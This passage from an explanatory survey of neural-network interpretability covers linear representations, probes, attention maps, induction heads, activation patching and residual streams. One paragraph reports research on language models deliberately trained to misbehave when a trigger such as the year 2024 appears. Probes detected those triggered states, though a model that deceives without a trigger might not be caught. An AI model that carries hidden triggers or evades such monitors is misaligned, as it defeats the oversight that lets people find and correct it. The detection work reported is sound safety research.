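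Some of the evidence that word vectors encode relations as directions holds up. In Linzen's main test, using the offset scored 29 points higher than the better of the two simple methods, so roughly half the score depended on it. A more direct approach is to compare the offsets themselves, without searching for an answer. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) rejects the analogy test as a useful measure, but accepts the evidence of *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) that word vectors encode some relations as directions, beyond what similarity explains. It also rejects one proposed explanation for the analogies, that "king" and "woman" together paraphrase "queen" and "man".

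### The linear representation hypothesis

Later language models compute new activations for a word each time it appears, so "bank" no longer has a single vector. Researchers nevertheless kept finding directions in those activations that corresponded to properties such as gender or sentiment. The linear representation hypothesis generalises these findings. If $h(x)$ is the list of activations that an input $x$ produces at some point in a network, then

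$$h(x)\approx\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

Each $\phi_i$ is a fixed direction that represents one feature, and $\alpha_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature in the input $x$. Barez and colleagues infer that the product $\phi_i\cdot h(x)$ should approximately measure the feature, and that adding a multiple of $\phi_i$ to the activations should change the model's behaviour accordingly.

For example, suppose two units have activations of 2 and 1, and the direction for "plural" is (0.6, 0.8), so neither unit represents "plural" on its own. The measurement is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Adding three times the direction changes the activations to 3.8 and 3.4 and raises the measurement to 5.

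*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two claims that researchers often merge: that activations are sums of directions, and that a weighted sum of the activations can recover each feature. Even if both are true, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of units. The superposition hypothesis builds on this possibility.

The strong form of the hypothesis covers every feature a network uses, while the weak form covers only some. Lee and colleagues object that the weak form is almost impossible to refute, because anyone can reply that a counterexample wasn't one of the "some". They want each claim to specify the model, layer, feature and data, and whether the network uses the feature or researchers can merely read it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) asks researchers to specify which representations they regard as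 equivalent. For instance, after the activations are stretched along one axis, a weighted sum can still separate singular from plural, but the angle between the "plural" and "gender" directions changes.

Lee and colleagues describe how Neel Nanda and others tried to use weighted sums to read the board from the activations of a network that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of feature, rising from 62 to 75 per cent for whether each piece was black or white to 99 per cent for whether it belonged to the player about to move. Colour is related to ownership by a function much like XOR, since a piece is black if it belongs to the current player and black is to move, or if neither is true. If the network encodes ownership and whose turn it is as two directions, a weighted sum can't combine them into colour, for the same reason that a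 single perceptron unit can't compute XOR.

Researchers have found directions for many other things, including the latitude and longitude of places, the release dates of books, political leaning and a model's tendency to refuse requests.

### Why would features be directions?

One explanation starts from the output. A language model usually ends with a softmax, so if $u_w$ is the output vector for word $w$,

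$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)}=h(x)\cdot(u_{\text{queen}}-u_{\text{king}})$$

Whenever the context makes "queen" more likely relative to "king", the last layer's activations must move along this one direction. Lee and colleagues cite Jiang and colleagues, who argued in a 2024 analysis that softmax and the usual training objective encourage linear structure more generally.

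The proofs apply only to the last layer, but experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle of a network. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

How often words appear together in the training data may also matter. Merullo and colleagues (2025) found that, in two language models, a linear formula could map countries to their capitals, which are often mentioned together, but failed for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. This fits Levy and Goldberg's account of word2vec, but so far it is only a correlation.

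### Days of the week in a circle

The best-known counterexamples are days and months. According to Lee and colleagues, Engels and others found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange them in circles. If Monday is day 0, an idealised version puts day $d$ at

$$\big(\cos(2\pi d/7),\ \sin(2\pi d/7)\big)$$

A circle suits a repeating sequence such as the days of the week because it puts Sunday next to Monday, whereas a line would put them at opposite ends. Moving three days ahead means rotating three-sevenths of a turn from any starting day.

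Adding a fixed offset doesn't work here. Tuesday − Monday + Thursday should give Friday, but the result is closest to Thursday, or to Wednesday once the three input words are excluded. The step from Thursday to Friday points in almost the opposite direction to the step from Monday to Tuesday.

This refutes the strong form of the hypothesis if "day of the week" is one feature that needs one direction. A weighted sum can still pick out any single day. The dot product with Monday's position is 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a cut-off of 0.8 separates Monday from the rest. A researcher who tested only for "Monday" would therefore find a direction without discovering that the days lie on a circle.

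Lee and colleagues also list several language models that represent numbers as spirals, and a recurrent network that encodes a symbol's position in a sequence by the size of its activations, so that the positions form layers like an onion's.

### Probes

Researchers often look for such directions with probes. In *Understanding Intermediate Layers Using Linear Classifier Probes*, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio (2016) attached a separate classifier to each layer of an image network, leaving the network unchanged. They found that the categories became steadily easier to separate in deeper layers. A deeper layer can't contain more information about an image than the pixels do, so the deeper layers must have made that information easier for a simple classifier to use.

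To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled inputs through the network, records the activations $h$ at one layer, and fits the weights of

$$\hat y=g(Wh+b)$$

where $g$ is usually softmax. The test uses inputs that played no part in the fitting. For a yes-or-no property, the probe's weights are a direction.

A probe with its own hidden layer can also find properties that aren't encoded linearly, but it may do much of the computation itself. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) gives the extreme example of systems that caption images by training a language model on the output of a fixed image network. The language model is technically a probe, but its command of English doesn't come from the image network.

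*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (John Hewitt and Percy Liang, 2019) proposed a way to detect this. Hewitt and Liang built a control task by giving each word a random label, the same one every time it appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They tested probes for parts of speech on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs.

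| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97% | 71% | 26 points |
| One hidden layer | 97% | 93% | 4 to 5 points |

The second probe's results are less convincing than the first's, even though the two look equally good, because the second also learns meaningless labels well. Bullinaria had used random groups of words for the same check in a much smaller network.

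### Present, but used?

Selectivity still doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. That information may be left over from an earlier step, or the probe may rely on something correlated with the property, such as how common a word is rather than its part of speech.

Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests this by removing the direction. If $w$ is the probe's list of weights, the new activations are

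$$\tilde h=h-\frac{h\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

With activations of 3 and 1 and weights of 1 and 1, this gives 1 and −1, and the probe's weighted sum falls from 4 to 0. Researchers fit a new probe and repeat the procedure until no linear probe succeeds. If the model then does worse at its task, it probably depended on the information, although the removal may have damaged other features too. If its performance doesn't change, the model may have another copy of the information elsewhere.

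Barez and colleagues now recommend simple probes with control tasks, followed by an intervention of this kind. They treat a probe alone as a source of hypotheses and advise against using one to judge whether a model is safe.

Probes can still be useful as alarms, because an alarm only needs the information to be present. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this on language models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger, such as the year 2024, appeared in the prompt. They built a direction from the difference between a model's activations after answering "yes" and "no" to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" None of these examples contained the trigger. The direction scored a prompt with the trigger higher than one without it more than 99 per cent of the time.

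MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that the result could be explained by the trigger changing the activations so much that many directions would have separated the two groups. The result is encouraging for models with a planted trigger, but a model that had learned to deceive without one might not show such an obvious difference.

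## Attention: visible links between words (2014 to 2026)

Attention weights are part of the network's own calculation, unlike a probe, which researchers add to the network. Anyone can display these weights as a table of links between words.

### The first attention tables

In 2014, a typical neural translation system used one recurrent network to compress the source sentence into a list of numbers of fixed length, and a second network to write the translation from that list. Long sentences did not fit well. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a separate list of hidden activations $h_j$ for each source word $j$. Before writing output word $i$, their network gives every source word a score and uses softmax to turn the scores into weights:

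$$e_{ij}=a(s_{i-1},h_j),\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{e_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{e_{ik}}},\qquad c_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}h_j$$

Here $s_{i-1}$ is the current state of the writing network, and $a$ is a small network trained along with the rest. The weighted sum $c_i$ helps determine the output word. With training sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.8 to 26.8.

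The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ form a table with a row for each French word and a column for each English one. Most of the large weights lie along the diagonal because the two languages usually put words in a similar order. For "European Economic Area", translated as "zone économique européenne", the large weights jump ahead to "Area" and then move back one word at a time. In another sentence, the row for "l'" has weight on both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the noun.

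The column labels are slightly misleading, because the activations at each position, $h_j$, contain information about the whole sentence, with an emphasis on word $j$. Two recurrent networks produce these activations, one running forwards and one backwards. A large weight on "Area" means that the network drew on the activations at that position, but some of the information there may have come from other words.

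### One attention head, step by step

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent networks and let the words of a sentence attend to one another. Their design, the transformer, represents each token (a word or part of a word) by a list of numbers. An attention head multiplies this list by three tables of weights to produce a query, a key and a value. The query and key determine how much one token attends to another, and the value is what the head passes on. If the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold these lists for all the tokens, the head computes

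$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of each key.

In an example with invented numbers, a head with $d_k=4$ processes "dogs often bark", and the query for "bark" is (2, 0, 2, 0).

| Word | Key | Query · key | Divided by $\sqrt4$ | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 6 | 3 | 0.84 | 4, 1 |
| often | 0, 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.11 | 0, 2 |
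| bark | 0, 1, 0, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 1, 0 |

The head's output for "bark" is 0.84 × (4, 1) + 0.11 × (0, 2) + 0.04 × (1, 0), or about (3.4, 1.1). Most of it comes from the value for "dogs", so later layers could use it to detect that the verb has a plural subject.

Without the division, "dogs" would get a weight of 0.98. Vaswani and colleagues divide because dot products grow with the length of the lists. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. Keys in the original transformer have 64 numbers, so undivided scores around 8 or −8 would be common. Softmax would then put nearly all the weight on one token, and the gradients would become too small for training to work well.

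Each attention layer in that model has eight heads. In language models that write text from left to right, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that attention could, as a "side benefit", make models more interpretable, and that many heads appeared to follow the structure of sentences.

An attention map shows only the weights. If the value for "dogs" had been (0, 0), the map would look the same, but the head would have passed on almost nothing.

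### Heads that follow grammar

BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a transformer trained mainly to fill in hidden words. Its smaller version has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested whether any of these 144 heads linked grammatically related words. For each word in a collection of newspaper sentences, they treated the other word it attended to most as the head's prediction of a grammatical link. They checked these predictions against links that people had marked, and compared the results with those of a simple rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance.

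| Link | Best head | Fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Noun to its article or other determiner | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Verb to its direct object | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition to its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Verb to its subject | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun to a noun that modifies it | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All links | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The first three results are striking because nobody had taught BERT grammar. The fifth result could easily come from choosing the best of 144 heads. No single head was good at grammar in general, but a probe that combined all the attention maps with word vectors found the right grammatical parent for 77 per cent of words. The probe did much worse on a BERT with mostly random weights. Another head linked expressions such as "she" to an earlier mention of the same person or thing with 65 per cent accuracy, close to the 69 per cent of a system of hand-written rules.

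In layers 6 to 10, over half of BERT's attention went to the markers that separate pieces of text. Clark and colleagues considered whether these markers collect information about the whole passage, but more than 90 per cent of the markers' own attention went to markers rather than to the passage's words. They suggested that a head attends to a marker when the head's function doesn't apply to a word. In the head for direct objects, for example, words other than nouns mostly attend to a marker. Gradients supported this, indicating that from the fifth layer on, changing the attention to the markers would barely affect BERT's output.

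Attention weights show where a head attends, and removing the head tests whether the model needs it. Elena Voita and colleagues (2019) removed 38 of the 48 heads in the part of a translation model that reads the source sentence, and its BLEU score fell by only 0.15. The heads removed last tended to have a recognisable function, such as following a grammatical link or attending to the neighbouring word.

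### Does attention explain an answer?

By 2019, many researchers were explaining a model's answer by highlighting the words with the largest attention weights. Jain and Wallace tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), mainly on LSTMs that read a text in both directions and then use attention to combine the hidden activations into one answer. The tasks included judging film reviews and finding diagnoses in hospital records.

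They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in the answer when the word is left out. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. For film reviews, $\tau$ between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, so the two agreed on the order of only about two-thirds of pairs. For sorting hockey messages from baseball messages, $\tau$ was about 0.1. The gradient and leave-one-out measures usually agreed more with each other than with attention.

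Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping everything else fixed. Randomly shuffling the weights often made little difference to the answer. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the answer by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the model had put most of its attention on "waste". Moving the attention to "was" left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01. Jain and Wallace concluded that neither word could be presented as *the* reason for the answer. Records of patients with diabetes were an exception. Changing the attention there often did change the answer, probably because a few words are enough to settle the diagnosis.

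The likely cause is the same mixing that affected the columns of the 2014 table. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simpler network that processes each word separately, $\tau$ for film reviews rose to about 0.65.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with gradients but objected to the altered attention weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation for an answer doesn't make the first one false.

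They ran four tests of their own:

- **Equal weights.** They forced the LSTM to attend equally to every word. On two news-sorting tasks this made almost no difference, so those tasks can't show whether attention explains anything. On diabetes, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- **Different starting points.** They retrained the model from different random weights to see how much attention varies normally. For short review sentences it was quite stable, but for patients without diabetes it varied a great deal.
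- **A trained adversary.** They trained a second LSTM to give the same answers as the first while attending to different words. This was possible, though its attention could not move as far as in Jain and Wallace's search without affecting the answers.
- **A simple guided model.** They gave fixed attention weights to a model that sees each word in isolation, then trained it on the task. The table shows its F1 scores.

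| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights do pick out informative words. The adversary's poor results are weaker evidence, because its training pushed attention away from the words the original LSTM had favoured. The adversary's weights were therefore always likely to help the simple model less, and we can infer little from this about which words either LSTM relied on.

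The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, from a faithful one, which describes what the model did. Their results support using attention as a rough guide to which words are informative, but they agree with Jain and Wallace that it should not be taken as the only faithful explanation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends that anyone who wants to know which input words mattered use a method designed for that purpose, such as a saliency method. Those methods also need checking, as the tests on image networks had shown.

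*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) describes a language model that sometimes uses a word after being told not to. Where the pull towards the forbidden word was strongest, the word's mention in the instruction received 1.1 per cent of the attention when the model failed and 1.2 per cent when it succeeded. "Do not" received 0.6 per cent in both cases. These averages over attention heads don't show why the model failed, though they could hide a difference in a few important heads.

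### From maps to weights

An attention map belongs to one piece of text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, looked for a description of a head that would hold for any text. If $x_i$ is the list of numbers at position $i$, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j$, leaving out the scaling. The head's output at position $i$ is

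$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,x_j$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $W_O$ converts the head's result back to the full length. The four tables of weights therefore act as two. The query-key (QK) circuit, $W_Q^T W_K$, determines where the head attends. The output-value (OV) circuit, $W_O W_V$, determines what it copies from there and how that affects the output. An attention map reflects only the first.

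In a model with one attention layer and nothing else between input and output, researchers can multiply these circuits by the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back, so that every entry refers to actual words. One entry shows how strongly "in" attends to an earlier "keep", and another shows how much attending to "keep" raises the probability of "mind". With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each circuit has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues could interpret any single entry but not comprehend the whole table at once.

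Researchers can also use the weights to explain a mistake that would be baffling from the model's output alone. A head can learn the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" by making "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and by raising the probability of both "mind" and "bay" when "keep" is attended to. But the words that the OV circuit makes more likely don't depend on which word is attending, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

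In one such model, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied, raising the probability of whatever word they attended to. These models were far simpler than the transformers people use, which also have hidden layers that process each position separately. Those layers contain about two-thirds of the weights, and Elhage and colleagues had little success interpreting them.

### Induction heads

In a model with two attention layers, heads can work together because each head adds its output to a running total at each position, which heads in later layers can use. Elhage and colleagues found pairs of heads that worked together in this way to continue repeated sequences, and called the second head in such a pair an induction head.

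Suppose a model has read "plum desk owl rain plum desk". The words are unrelated in meaning, but the best guess for the next word is "owl", because "owl" followed "desk" earlier.

1. A head in the first layer attends from every word to the one before it and copies that word's identity forward. The position of "owl" now also holds the information "the previous word was *desk*".
2. At the final "desk", the induction head in the second layer produces a query that amounts to "find a position whose previous word was *desk*".
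3. The induction head's keys use the information that the first head copied:

| Position | Word | Previous word, from the first head | Match for "desk"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | plum | none | No |
| 2 | desk | plum | No |
| 3 | owl | desk | Yes |
| 4 | rain | owl | No |
| 5 | plum | rain | No |
| 6 | desk | plum | No |

4. The head attends to position 3, and its OV circuit copies "owl", raising the probability that "owl" comes next.

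Elhage and colleagues tested this on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. The heads still attended where the explanation predicted. The weights also fit the explanation, since these heads' QK circuits matched identical tokens and their OV circuits copied them. When an induction head finds no match, it attends to the first token and does nothing, much as BERT's heads attend to the separator markers.

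This answers the 2019 dispute more precisely. If a head acts alone, its attention map is a good guide to which word it used. The map of an induction head correctly shows a link from "desk" to "owl", but the head makes that link because of another head's output. Someone who saw only the map might look for the reason in the two words themselves.

Catherine Olsson and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, asked whether these heads explain how language models learn from context, meaning that they predict a text better as they process more of it, with no change to their weights. The researchers measured this ability by comparing a model's error on the 500th token of a text with its error on the 50th. In transformers with two or more layers, the ability improved abruptly early in training, during the same short period in which induction heads formed. One-layer models,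 which can't form these heads in the usual way, showed no such jump.

Two experiments gave stronger evidence than this coincidence. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that each key could include information from the previous token, one-layer models also made the jump, and deeper models made it earlier. In small models with only attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated most of the learning from context. For large models, the evidence was mainly that induction heads and learning from context appeared together. Some heads in those models did more than copy exactly. For example, one attended to the matching place in a translation of the same sentence.

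The case is strong for small models and repeated text, but weaker for the ability users notice most, learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt (2025) removed different kinds of heads from 12 language models and found that this ability depended more on "function vector" heads, which encode the task itself, than on induction heads, especially in larger models. Many of the function vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training, so induction may be a step towards them.

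### Activation patching and the indirect-object circuit

Ablation can damage a model in ways unrelated to the researcher's question. In activation patching, the researcher instead runs the model on two similar inputs, then copies one activation from the first run into the second to see how the output changes.

Consider these two sentences:

- "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
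- "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"

A good model continues the first with "Mary" and the second with "John". Let $D$ be the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", and suppose $D$ is 3 for the first sentence and −3 for the second. If copying one head's output from the first run into the second raises $D$ from −3 to 0, the share of the difference that this head restores is

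$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{second}}}{D_{\text{first}}-D_{\text{second}}}=\frac{0-(-3)}{3-(-3)}=0.5$$

The sentences differ only in who gives the drink, so the head must carry information related to the giver. General damage to the model's grammar would probably not have this effect.

Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used a version of this method on GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 heads. They took replacement activations from sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, which removed the information about which name was repeated. They also patched individual connections between heads. They first found the heads that directly affected the choice of name, then the heads that affected those, and so on back to the input. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. The table describes what they do with the first sentence above.

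| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and record that the name is repeated |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy the first "John" to the next position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that copy to detect the repetition by a second route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry this information to the last word and turn later heads away from "John" |
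| Name movers | 3 | Attend from the last word to "Mary" and copy it |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Do the same job if the name movers are missing |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |

In effect, the circuit finds the names, rules out the repeated one and copies the other. When Wang and colleagues replaced the activity of all other heads with averages, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name.

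Removing the three name movers reduced that preference by only about 5 per cent, because the backup heads took over. Researchers using ablation alone would have missed the name movers' role, but patching showed what those heads did in the intact model.

Wang and colleagues found that the explanation isn't complete. If it were, removing any group of heads should affect the circuit and the full model in the same way, but for some groups the effects were very different. The figure of 87 per cent also comes from one particular test, and Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders (2024) showed that a circuit's score can change greatly with small details of the test, such as whether researchers remove heads or connections and what they put in their place.

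Jatin Nainani and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small on sentences in which both names appear twice. The rule "choose the name that isn't repeated" gives no answer for these sentences, yet the model and the circuit both still did well. The heads that Wang's team identified are evidently useful beyond the original sentences, but the description of what they compute is too simple.

### Rediscovery and reply

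As work of this kind spread, researchers in language processing complained that they had done much of it before. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) collected examples. Yonatan Belinkov wrote that one paper failed to engage with about five years of earlier research. Jacob Andreas joked about "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". A popular guide to the field traced activation patching to a 2022 paper, though Jesse Vig and Atticus Geiger, each with colleagues, had used it on neural networks in 2020.

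Saphra and Wiegreffe, both language-processing researchers, trace the split to its history. Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits in image networks from saliency maps, then the dominant method for interpreting those networks. Studying internal mechanisms was new in image research, but language researchers had already spent years working with probes, attention maps and single neurons. The circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021. Many newcomers then arrived through AI safety and published on blogs and forums that language researchers didn't read, and popular introductions listed only work from 2021 or 2022 onward.

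Supporters of the mechanistic approach defended it by arguing that their detailed accounts gave more insight into how models behave, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025). Earlier studies had described predictable heads one at a time, and Saphra and Wiegreffe grant that research on induction heads went further by explaining how two heads interact. They also credit the newcomers with bringing the field energy, money and popularity.

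The complaint seems fair for some methods of studying attention and too broad for others. Clark and colleagues had matched heads to functions in 2019, and patching clearly predates the work that made it famous. But expanding the weights of a pair of heads into an algorithm has no obvious predecessor in the BERT studies. Elhage and colleagues also cited the earlier research on attention heads, said they were following its lead, and did not claim that all their ideas were new. Researchers who came after them more often failed to read older work.

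### Open weights and newer kinds of attention

Both communities depended on models that anyone could download. Clark and colleagues could examine BERT because Google had published its weights, and Wang and colleagues could patch GPT-2 small because OpenAI had done the same in 2019. A customer who can only send text to a model and read the reply can't overwrite a head's output. In 2023, the non-profit EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of language models with 154 versions of each saved at different points in training, so outsiders can watch structures such as induction heads form.

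Later changes to attention have affected what researchers can read. Many programs now compute attention in small blocks and never store the full map, because a single head's map for a 100,000-token text has 10 billion cells. Researchers who want the map have to calculate it separately. In many models, several heads also share keys and values. Llama 3 8B, for instance, has 32 heads per layer but only eight sets of keys and values, so patching one key changes the scores of four heads.

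Most recent models also encode word order by rotating queries and keys, so that a score depends on the distance between two tokens:

$$\text{score}_{ij}=x_i^T\,W_Q^T\,R_{j-i}\,W_K\,x_j$$

The rotation $R_{j-i}$ sits in the middle of the QK circuit, so a head has a different table for each distance between two tokens. This makes it easy for a head to attend to the previous token, but researchers can no longer summarise where it attends with a single table.

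Changes to softmax may also make attention maps easier to read. Softmax forces a head's weights to add up to 1 even when the head has nothing to copy, which is probably why so much attention ends up on separator markers and first tokens. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models (2025) add a learned number to the softmax denominator, so a head's weights on actual tokens can add up to less than 1 when it has nothing to copy.

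DeepSeek-V3.2, another open-weight model from 2025, attends to only part of a long text. For each new token, a small extra component scores all the earlier tokens and passes at most 2,048 of them to the main attention. The main attention map is blank for the rest, so researchers would have to study this component to find out why the model overlooked a sentence.

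## Skip connections: a running sum that every layer reads (2015 to 2026)

The running total that lets induction heads work together comes from image networks, where researchers had introduced it to solve a problem with training.

### Why deeper networks got worse

By 2015, adding layers to an image network improved its accuracy only up to a point, then lowered it. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (Kaiming He and colleagues, 2015) showed that overfitting wasn't the cause, because the deeper networks also made more mistakes on their training images. This was odd because a 34-layer network could match an 18-layer one by copying the smaller network's layers and having the other 16 pass their input on unchanged. Training didn't find a solution even that good.

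Their remedy was to have each block of two or three layers compute a correction to its input instead of a replacement for it:

$$y = x + F(x)$$

If $x$ is (3, 1) and the block computes (−0.2, 0.5), the output is (2.8, 1.5). The path that carries $x$ past the layers is called a skip connection. With it, training can make a block leave its input unchanged by shrinking the block's weights to zero, which is much easier than learning to reproduce the input through several layers of ReLUs. The table shows how often each network's top prediction was wrong on ImageNet photographs.

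| Layers | Without skip connections | With skip connections |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| 34 | 28.5% | 25.0% |

The team won the 2015 ImageNet competition with networks of up to 152 layers. Their top five guesses missed the right answer for 3.57 per cent of images, less than a quarter of the AlexNet team's error rate three years earlier.

A skip connection lets an error signal through even if $F$ passes back almost nothing, because the derivative of $y$ with respect to $x$ is 1 plus the derivative of $F$. Skip connections are therefore commonly said to help by keeping the gradient from vanishing. But Kaiming He's team had checked the gradients in their plain networks, found them to be a healthy size, and thought vanishing gradients were unlikely to be the cause of those networks' training problems.

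Residual networks descend from highway networks, which Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Jürgen Schmidhuber published earlier in 2015. Highway networks carry information past each layer through gates modelled on those of the LSTM. An LSTM cell keeps its contents from one time step to the next by adding to them, and a residual network does much the same from one layer to the next, without gates.

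### Deleting and shuffling layers

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), Andreas Veit, Michael Wilber and Serge Belongie removed whole layers from trained networks without retraining them. In a plain network, removing any one layer reduced accuracy to about chance. In a residual network with 54 blocks, removing one block usually made almost no difference. The exceptions were blocks that also changed the size of the grids. When Veit and colleagues removed several blocks or swapped their order, errors rose gradually.

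Veit and colleagues explained this by counting routes. At each block, information can go through the layers or around them, so three blocks give $2^3 = 8$ routes, and deleting one block leaves four. A plain network has only one route, and deleting any layer cuts it. With 54 blocks, most routes pass through about half of them, but Veit and colleagues found that nearly all the gradient during training came from routes through only 5 to 17 blocks.

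Counting routes gives a useful picture of the network, but not an exact decomposition. The second block computes $F_2(x+F_1(x))$, and because $F_2$ is nonlinear, its output can't be split into separate parts due to $x$ and $F_1(x)$. The routes also share weights, unlike the members of a true ensemble.

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber offered a different explanation in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016). They proposed that neighbouring blocks refine the same features instead of building new ones. If so, a block that receives its input one step early gets a rougher but still usable version of its usual input. This also explains why swapping blocks does limited damage, and it suggests that a researcher might read several layers with the same tool.

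Vedang Lad, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found something similar in language models. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), they deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy.

### The residual stream

In a transformer, the running total at each position in the text is a list of numbers that Elhage and colleagues called the residual stream. It starts as the token's own vector, $x_0$. In a two-layer model, each layer adds the output of its attention heads, $a$, and then the output of its feedforward layer, $m$, the hidden layer that processes each position separately. The final state is

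$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + a_1 + m_1 + a_2 + m_2$$

Each term depends on the ones before it. For example, the model computes $m_1$ from $x_0 + a_1$. But once the model has processed a text, all five terms are known lists of numbers, and the sum is exact.

To score a possible next word $w$, the model rescales the final state and takes its dot product with an output vector $u_w$. If $s$ is the scale for this text, the score is

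$$\frac{u_w\cdot x_0}{s}+\frac{u_w\cdot a_1}{s}+\frac{u_w\cdot m_1}{s}+\frac{u_w\cdot a_2}{s}+\frac{u_w\cdot m_2}{s}$$

A researcher can therefore measure how much each part added to the score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this direct logit attribution, where a logit is a score before softmax. Suppose a model reads "The keys to the cabinet" and must choose between "are" and "is". The invented numbers below show how much each part contributes to the score for "are" minus the score for "is".

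| Part | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Token vector | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Attention, layer 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Feedforward, layer 1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Attention, layer 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Feedforward, layer 2 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

The model gives "are" about 20 times the probability of "is", since their logits differ by 3 and $e^3 \approx 20$. Attention in the second layer contributes 2.4 of that difference, which the researcher can divide among the layer's heads.

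The method measures only direct effects. In an induction circuit, the first head may add almost nothing to the score for the right word, yet the second head can't find that word without the first head's output. Activation patching reveals such indirect effects better.

### What one neuron writes

The same accounting works for single neurons. Leaving out biases, a standard feedforward layer computes

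$$m(x)=\sum_i f(k_i\cdot x)\,v_i$$

where $k_i$ holds the weights into hidden neuron $i$ and $v_i$ the weights out of it. Training fixes $v_i$, so the neuron adds the same vector to the stream every time, and the text only determines how much of it. If $v_i$ is (0.2, −0.4) and the activation is 1.5, the neuron adds (0.3, −0.6). The dot product $u_w\cdot v_i$ shows how strongly the neuron directly promotes word $w$.

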